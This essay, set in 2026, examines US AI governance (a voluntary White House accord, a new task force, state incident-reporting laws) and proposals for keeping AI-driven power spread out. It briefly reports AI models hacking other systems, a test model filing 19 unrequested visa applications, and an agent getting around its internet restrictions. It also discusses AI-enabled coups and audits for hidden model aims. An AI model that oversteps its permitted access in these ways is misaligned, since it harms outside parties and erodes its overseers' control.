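On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team, an outside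 auditor and a committee of the board check these controls.

An outside auditor could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty, and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies therefore gave up very little, and the arrangement did not replace any rules that the government had been about to impose.

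The administration's tone changed within two weeks. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Anthropic then told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and another in May. The department had not processed any of them. The task force responded that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and fix them, and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

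The task force described incident reporting as a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how officials would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report. The task force's charter proposes only to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to report incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to send Trump its findings, so they should arrive around February 2027. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the group had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

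State laws do impose some binding duties. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. California defines these incidents narrowly, and unwanted visa applications probably would not qualify. The White House wants Congress to override many state AI laws, yet its own task force demands, without legal force, something similar to what the two states' laws require.

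### Why are companies slowing themselves down?

In 2026, AI companies set stricter limits on themselves than the federal government set on them. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused further work on its most capable models because an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. Anthropic suspended its riskier training and some outside tests for several weeks in the summer.

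The companies also asked for outside control. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

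OpenAI's decision to shelve its model was partly genuine restraint, since it risked losing customers to Anthropic and Google, which released Claude Opus 5.5 and announced Gemini 4, respectively, in the same fortnight. But a company whose systems break into other people's computers has to fix the problem anyway, much as an airline has to ground a plane with a faulty engine.

The companies may also have feared the state. Hacking is a crime, a senator had opened an investigation into OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made an unresolved scandal costly. But OpenAI's August pause came about two months before the FTC's demands, and the Trump administration was promising not to "stifle" AI. Lawsuits and nervous investors may have worried the companies more than regulators did.

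Companies that ask for regulation can also influence what it contains. A single national law might replace stricter state laws, as much of the industry wants. Established companies can afford audits more easily than new competitors. An industry agreement to slow down could even protect the leading companies from competition with each other, and competition law normally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. This is a good reason for a public authority to set the terms, though it does not make Amodei's proposal insincere.

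These motives are compatible, and we can't tell from the public record how much each one mattered. A company's actions when safety hurts its business are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic once promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened that promise, so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Voters had no say in either decision. Even if the company paused sincerely, it would still decide when to stop and when to start again.

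### Unable to act, or unwilling?

The events of 2026 support two quite different accounts of how governments are doing.

On the more reassuring account, governments can compel AI companies whenever they choose. Trump cut Anthropic off from federal agencies in an afternoon, and Italy's regulator changed how OpenAI treated its users within a month. Democracies write new laws more slowly, partly so that the people affected can object. Lin ruled that officials who moved in hours had punished a company illegally, which shows the value of that caution. On this account, Washington's restraint over safety incidents is a policy that voters can change. Voters have already given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, although Trump can still veto bills.

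The more worrying explanation is that governments act late because they know too little and have reasons not to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face disclosed the year's most important incidents, and the State Department seems to have learned about the visa applications from Anthropic. A regulator that relies on companies to disclose incidents cannot easily tell whether a month without reports was safe. The United States also wants to stay ahead of China, and European governments want to attract AI investment. Those goals make strict rules less attractive to officials, even when they have the legal power to impose them.

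The worrying account better explains the pattern in Washington. Federal officials acted fastest and most harshly against a company that wanted tighter limits on their use of AI. When models broke into other organisations' computers, the main federal responses were a voluntary agreement, a request for documents and a duty with no stated penalty for breaching it. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, are now vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force. Having so much of its power in a few offices makes it easy for the administration to treat companies that criticise it more strictly than those that do not.

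So far, governments have failed to keep pace mostly because they lack the will, which is easier to correct than a lack of power. But they could also come to lack the power if agencies grow more dependent on AI systems that only one or two companies can supply. In February 2027, the task force may recommend a legal duty to report incidents, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to back that duty with real penalties. If Congress took as long as New York did, companies would have to comply from about December 2028.

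## What could keep power spread out, and who would hold it then?

A legal duty to report incidents would give officials more information about AI companies but leave the companies just as rich. Economists, politicians and some of the companies have proposed much stronger measures, from taxes to public ownership. Each would give some of the companies' power to somebody else, who might be harder to restrain.

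| Proposal | What it would mainly limit | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive taxes on capital and inheritance | wealth turning into political control | legislators and tax officials |
| Company pledges to share profits | profits pooling in a few firms | whoever runs the company's fund |
| Public stakes in AI companies | profits pooling, and also political control if the shares carry votes | the body that holds the shares |
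| Separating chips, cloud and models | profits pooling | regulators and smaller companies |
| Open-weight release | profits pooling | anyone with enough computers |
| Access to the best AI for public bodies | governments acting too late | legislatures, courts and auditors |
| Collective bargaining over data | people losing bargaining power | organisations that negotiate for them |
| Published rules, audits and whistleblowing | governments acting too late | regulators and journalists |
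| Nationalisation | profits pooling and companies' political control | the head of government |

### Taxing capital and inheritance

Trammell and Patel would tax capital at rates that rise with the size of a fortune, to stop the largest fortunes from outgrowing the others. If a fortune grows 10% a year in an economy that grows 6%, its size relative to the economy doubles in about 19 years. An annual tax of a little under 4% would prevent that.

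The tax would discourage saving. This does limited harm today, because growth in rich countries comes mostly from better technology. If robots could build more robots without workers, saving would drive growth, and the tax would slow it. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth. They point out that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid the slowdown, but ownership could still end up with very few people.

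They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing people while they are alive. But foundations and some family trusts can last indefinitely. American foundations must usually spend 5% of their assets a year, which would barely slow the growth of a foundation that earned 30% a year.

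Owners can also avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel give three reasons why automation would make this easier:

1. Owners can already move capital gradually by building new machines abroad, and faster growth and obsolescence would speed this up.
2. Factories that run without workers could go anywhere, including places with few people or no skilled ones.
3. New technology might let owners put productive machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

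A treaty on minimum tax rates would help, but it would be hard to enforce. Today, other countries can punish a small tax haven at little cost to themselves, because a place with few workers has a small economy. After full automation, the haven might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous.

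Taxing land and natural resources avoids the problem because their owners cannot move them abroad. But if land and natural resources earn 5% of income in the United States, as they do worldwide, even a 100% tax on those earnings would raise only about $1.6 trillion a year, or $4,600 per person. A government could also base a company's payments on its sales within the country, an idea that Growiec and colleagues discuss, because a company can move its data centres more easily than its customers. This works only while those customers still have money to spend.

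### What should a government tax?

A tax on AI use does badly in Growiec and colleagues' comparison. They consider a "token tax", which charges for each fragment of text that a model processes. It could raise useful money at first but would become irrelevant once nearly all income went to the owners of chips and robots. Taxes on computing hardware and robots would remain useful even then.

A consumption tax could work well during the transition, when wages are falling but people still do much of the work. It would fail if the economy came to use most of its output for something other than human consumption. An owner who put nearly all his profits into more machines would pay almost no tax.

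Growiec and colleagues also examine a plan by Larsen and others to cap the production of robots and computing hardware. Governments would auction permits to build them and pay the money to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on later profits. But the officials who set the cap would control how fast the whole economy could grow, and a company with friends among them could try to keep its rivals short of permits.

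Governments could then share the money as a universal basic income or create "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. If capital income grows 10% a year, a fixed cash payment will fall to 15% of its original value relative to that income after 20 years. Capital owners would have good reason to lobby against raising the payment. A right to a share of capital income would grow automatically, though politicians could still change the rules, as Alaska's politicians have done with its dividend.

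People must not be able to sell these rights, or ownership would soon concentrate again. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed money. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policy most likely to reduce inequality permanently is either basic capital or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income.

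### Promises to share a windfall

Before they know how large their profits will be, companies could also promise to share them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies make a binding commitment to give away part of any profits that are extremely large relative to the world economy. Signing early would cost a company little, because it will probably never earn that much.

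Suppose a company promised to pay out a fifth of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, with world output at roughly $100 trillion. It would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $1 trillion, almost four times Nvidia's latest annualized profit. If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion. By then it might be powerful enough to get the promise changed, or it could book the profits in an affiliate that had never made the promise.

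Anthropic made a smaller promise in October 2026. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund if shareholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a baseline. At the listing price, and counting only issued shares, the first 5% was worth about $55 billion, or $160 per American. If each 50% step builds on the last, the company's value would have to reach 7.6 times the baseline before the fund could hold 15%.

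Unlike a windfall clause, this would provide money without waiting for enormous profits. But Anthropic would own the fund and its board would decide whether to make the later additions, so the public would gain no control. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share, then priced at about $146, to "every kid in America".

### Public stakes and wealth funds

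A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's plan, in which the fund would invest both in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory".

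People who agree on little else support the idea. President Trump said in June that a government stake could be "a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic favoured capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

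Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill on 18 June. It would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An annual payout of 5% would give each American a little over $1,000.

A 5% stake would pay far less. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion, which would give each person less than $120 a year at the same payout rate. They argue for a permanent fund like Norway's, because a fund that sells its shares to pay current bills eventually runs out.

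The payments would be larger if AI came to dominate the economy. Suppose AI profits reached 20% of a $31 trillion economy, or $6.2 trillion a year, and a public fund owned 20% of the firms. The fund's share would be $1.24 trillion, or about $3,650 a year for each of 340 million people. That is less than a quarter of the $16,000 poverty line for someone living alone. To pay everyone $16,000, the fund would have to own about 88% of the firms.

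This example assumes that AI companies earn more than all American companies do today and pay out every dollar. If they kept half to build data centres, each person would get about $1,825 in cash, although the fund's shares should become more valuable. If the economy tripled and AI profits remained the same share of it, paying out all the profits would give each person almost $11,000. A public stake can spread the gains from growth, but a modest one would not replace most people's wages.

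Owning shares also brings control only if the shares carry votes. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmed Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes Sanders as also wanting the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

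The commission would be a real check on the companies if its members were independent, which would depend on whether the president could dismiss them. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had tried to prevent this. A president who controlled the commission could influence every large AI company in the country at once.

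Owning the companies might also make the government less willing to regulate them. If a new safety law reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper, and voters might blame the law when their payments fell. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* raises this conflict of interest and adds that a stake could make a government bailout more likely. OpenAI was discussing a government stake while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models.

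The US government already has some experience as a shareholder. The Trump administration has announced 43 deals that involve shares or rights to acquire them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Its $8.9 billion investment in the chip maker Intel has paid off so far, rising to as much as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion. But analysts say many of the deals rest on untested legal authority, and no single official manages them, so they are a poor basis for a fund that families might rely on for income.

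### Separating the layers and opening the models

Competition authorities could try to prevent profits from concentrating in a few companies. Sanders's bill would make large companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. A government could go further and forbid any company from doing all three of making chips, renting out computing and training models. Google would then have to sell or spin off parts of the company, and its cloud business would no longer have a reason to favour Google's models.

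Congress tried something similar with the railroads in 1906. Some railroads owned coal mines and could overcharge rival mines for transport, so Congress banned railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that railroads could still carry coal from a separate company whose shares they owned. An AI law could fail the same way if it split Google's cloud from its own models but let Google keep its stake in Anthropic.

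Separation would also leave each layer concentrated. Nvidia could keep its very high margins on chips, and training a frontier model would remain expensive. It might cost more if companies could no longer design their chips and models together.

Releasing a model's weights openly would let many more people use it without its developer's permission. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that this would spread power by itself. The best closed models may stay ahead, and those with the most money can do the most with a free model. A small business might run one copy while a cloud company runs a million. A developer also can't take back an open-weight model if people find a dangerous use for it.

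### Giving public bodies the best systems

A legislature could ask for access to the same AI that companies and ministers use. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests sharing the best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. A congressional committee could then test an industry's economic estimates itself, and a judge could work through a million pages of evidence within days with the AI's help.

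This is one of the cheaper proposals, and it would address a problem that laws often don't, which is that officials may not understand what a company is doing. But a legislature that relied on a company's own system might get biased advice about that company. The legislature would need models from several suppliers, and computers that neither the companies nor the executive branch could switch off. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no one country controls all the best AI.

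### Collective bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues want people who produce information, such as journalists, scientists and artists, to negotiate with AI companies as a group. One writer has almost no leverage, because a company can train its model without her work. If an organisation represented most writers in a field, it could refuse access to their work until the company agreed to pay them, limit how it used the work and report on that use.

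Competition law is an obstacle, since an agreement among sellers about terms can count as an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to make clear that groups of sellers that make such agreements are legal, but acknowledge that these groups could become harmful cartels. High licence fees might then protect the largest AI companies, which could afford them more easily than newcomers.

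Authors have won money by acting together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. At its October 2026 run rate, the company takes in that much in about a week. The payment was large for many authors, but it barely changed who has power over AI. Authors would have even less leverage if AI systems learned mostly from their own experiments and needed less new human work.

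### Rules, audits and whistleblowers

Hadshar's list for 80,000 Hours also includes making companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. Outsiders could then check whether the rules forbid helping anyone seize power illegally, and complain if the rules don't. Published rules are useful only if the company trains the model on them, so auditors would need access to the model and its training records.

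An audit might reveal that a model favours its maker or secretly obeys one person. But if the company's AI was much more advanced than the auditor's tools, finding no problem would be weak evidence that none existed. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract also has an incentive to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company.

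Whistleblowers can reveal what an audit misses. California already protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report serious dangers, and Hadshar favors strengthening such protections. If AI replaced most of the staff, few people would be left to report problems, and oversight would have to rely more on audits and records.

These measures are popular with people who worry about AI for other reasons, and they don't require anyone to agree on how to divide the profits. But they take very little power away from a company, because somebody with authority has to act on what the auditor or whistleblower finds.

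### Nationalisation and the danger from governments

A government could take over the AI companies completely. It would own their profits, direct their staff and decide what their systems did. Private owners could no longer use AI wealth to buy political influence. Nationalisation would in one respect be easier than it is with oil companies operating abroad, because most leading AI companies have their headquarters and many of their data centres in the United States.

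American conservatives disagree about even a partial takeover. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that it appealed to some conservatives (Ma, 2026). Trump's interest in small ownership stakes also suggests that party loyalty will not determine who supports such plans.

The greater problem is who would command the systems afterwards. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Hadshar notes in her 80,000 Hours profile that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But obedient AI could replace the many people whose help plotters have usually needed. An elected president, a general or a company executive could lead such a coup, and executives and officials could also work together.

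Hadshar points out that stricter government control of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. For example, in its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's demands because it was a private company with access to the courts. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth or the president could have replaced its managers.

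The United States has run a state monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In 1946 Congress put nuclear materials under a civilian commission and created a congressional committee to oversee it, while private contractors ran many of the plants. American democracy survived, but the president gained sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and Congress has never taken it back. AI would be a greater temptation because a president could use it to write laws, monitor critics or replace disobedient officials, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

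A government that nationalised AI could divide control of it. Military systems could follow the law instead of one person's orders, and changing their instructions could require approval from several institutions. Congress, the courts and state governments could have their own copies of the AI. These safeguards seem worth having under private ownership too, but officials who wanted more power could try to remove them. The safeguards would be most secure if the power to remove them were split between rival parties or branches of government.

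### One developer or many?

Some people who worry about AI safety would prefer fewer developers. A company without competitors has less reason to rush a model out before testing it. Having fewer companies could also give criminals fewer chances to obtain a system that helps them make a biological weapon. Hadshar's profile takes these arguments seriously and leaves open whether concentration would reduce the other risks from AI overall.

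Whether having more developers makes a catastrophe more likely depends partly on how many of them have to fail to cause one. Suppose one failure is enough, and each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a model that enables a catastrophe. The risk is 5% with one developer and about 26% with six, if their mistakes are independent. If racing doubled each developer's risk, the total for six would be about 47%.

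Having more AI developers makes it harder to carry out a plot that works only if none of them exposes it. If each developer independently has a 50% chance of exposing the plot, it has a 50% chance of staying secret with one developer but less than a 2% chance with six. The real advantage of having more developers would be smaller, because the same government might pressure all six, and companies that own shares in one another may prefer to stay quiet.

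Deliberately reducing the number of developers also has dangers. If companies or countries expect only one to survive, each has more reason to take risks to be that one. Some measures avoid the trade-off. For example, an audit for hidden instructions can detect both tampering by an executive and aims that a model has developed without anyone intending it.

Governments could also set different rules for different capabilities. Many companies could sell systems that do accounts or design bridges, while only a few supervised laboratories could work with systems able to design a virus. That would keep most economic power spread out without giving everyone access to the most dangerous tools. Somebody would still have to decide what was too dangerous to share, and a company or a president could abuse that decision to keep rivals out.
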